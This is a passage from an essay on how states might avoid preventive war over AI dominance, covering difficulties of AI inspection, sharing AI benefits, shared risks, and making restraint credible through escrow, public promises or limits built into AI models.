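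Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain why nuclear inspections are a poor guide to inspecting AI. Nuclear technology has few uses, and its plants are visible. Civilian and military AI may be functionally identical, so an inspector who could tell them apart would probably also learn commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" whose members would make their military systems recognisable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks. This could make declared weapons easier to monitor, but it would not expose a civilian model secretly used to design new ones.

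### Sharing the gains

A state has less reason to attack a programme that benefits it. The leading state could offer its rivals medical discoveries, cheap access to its models or a share of the technology. Mueller includes technology-sharing among the inducements that could make peace more attractive than an attack. Brundage suggests giving states that follow safety rules early access to AI's commercial benefits.

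The leader could stop sharing the benefits of its AI once it no longer feared an attack. Handing over a working model would be harder to reverse, but it would give up much of the leader's advantage, and the rival might use the model to develop weapons. Regular access to medicines is easier to offer but also easier to cut off. The leader may therefore be least willing to share the benefits that would help most to prevent war.

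Shared dangers could help too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to examine the AI race and finds that risks such as misuse or loss of control over AI could create conditions for cooperation. Both governments would have to take those risks seriously, because a government that thought only its rival would lose control might still race.

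### Restraint that a rival can observe

Patell and Guest address the commitment problem by asking how the United States could show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI made it easy to do so. Its good behaviour now would prove little, because it would have far more power later and its leaders or their aims might change.

Costly signals also work badly here. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war. A government that did not want to dominate anyone would accept losses of up to 30 to avoid the war. A government that expected to gain 100 from dominance would accept up to 130, because the war would also take away its chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore make any costly gesture that the restrained one would make. Mobilisation could signal resolve in the earlier example because the bluffer had more to lose from it.

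A penalty for breaking the promise would be more convincing. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it violated another state's sovereignty. But the deposit would have to be worth more than 100 in this example, and it would have to be held by someone a dominant United States could not coerce. Public promises have the same weakness, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States.

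The most ambitious option is to build restraint into the AI. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and these could include respect for other states' sovereignty. If every American system reliably refused to help overthrow a foreign government, the rival would have much less to fear. Nobody can yet make a model refuse that reliably, and the model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limit. Even then, people could overthrow a foreign government with weapons the model had invented for another purpose. A limit that no one could remove would also stop developers from correcting a dangerous mistake.

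A commitment to restraint can prevent an attack even if the rival only partly believes it. For example, a rival might think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall danger would be 15 per cent. If the rival would attack only when the danger was above 10 per cent, the United States would need to reduce the last figure from 60 per cent to 40 per cent or less. Regular diplomacy, public rules and partial technical limits might together achieve that, especially if the rival expected to catch up within a few years. They would probably not be enough if the rival was already certain of all three outcomes.
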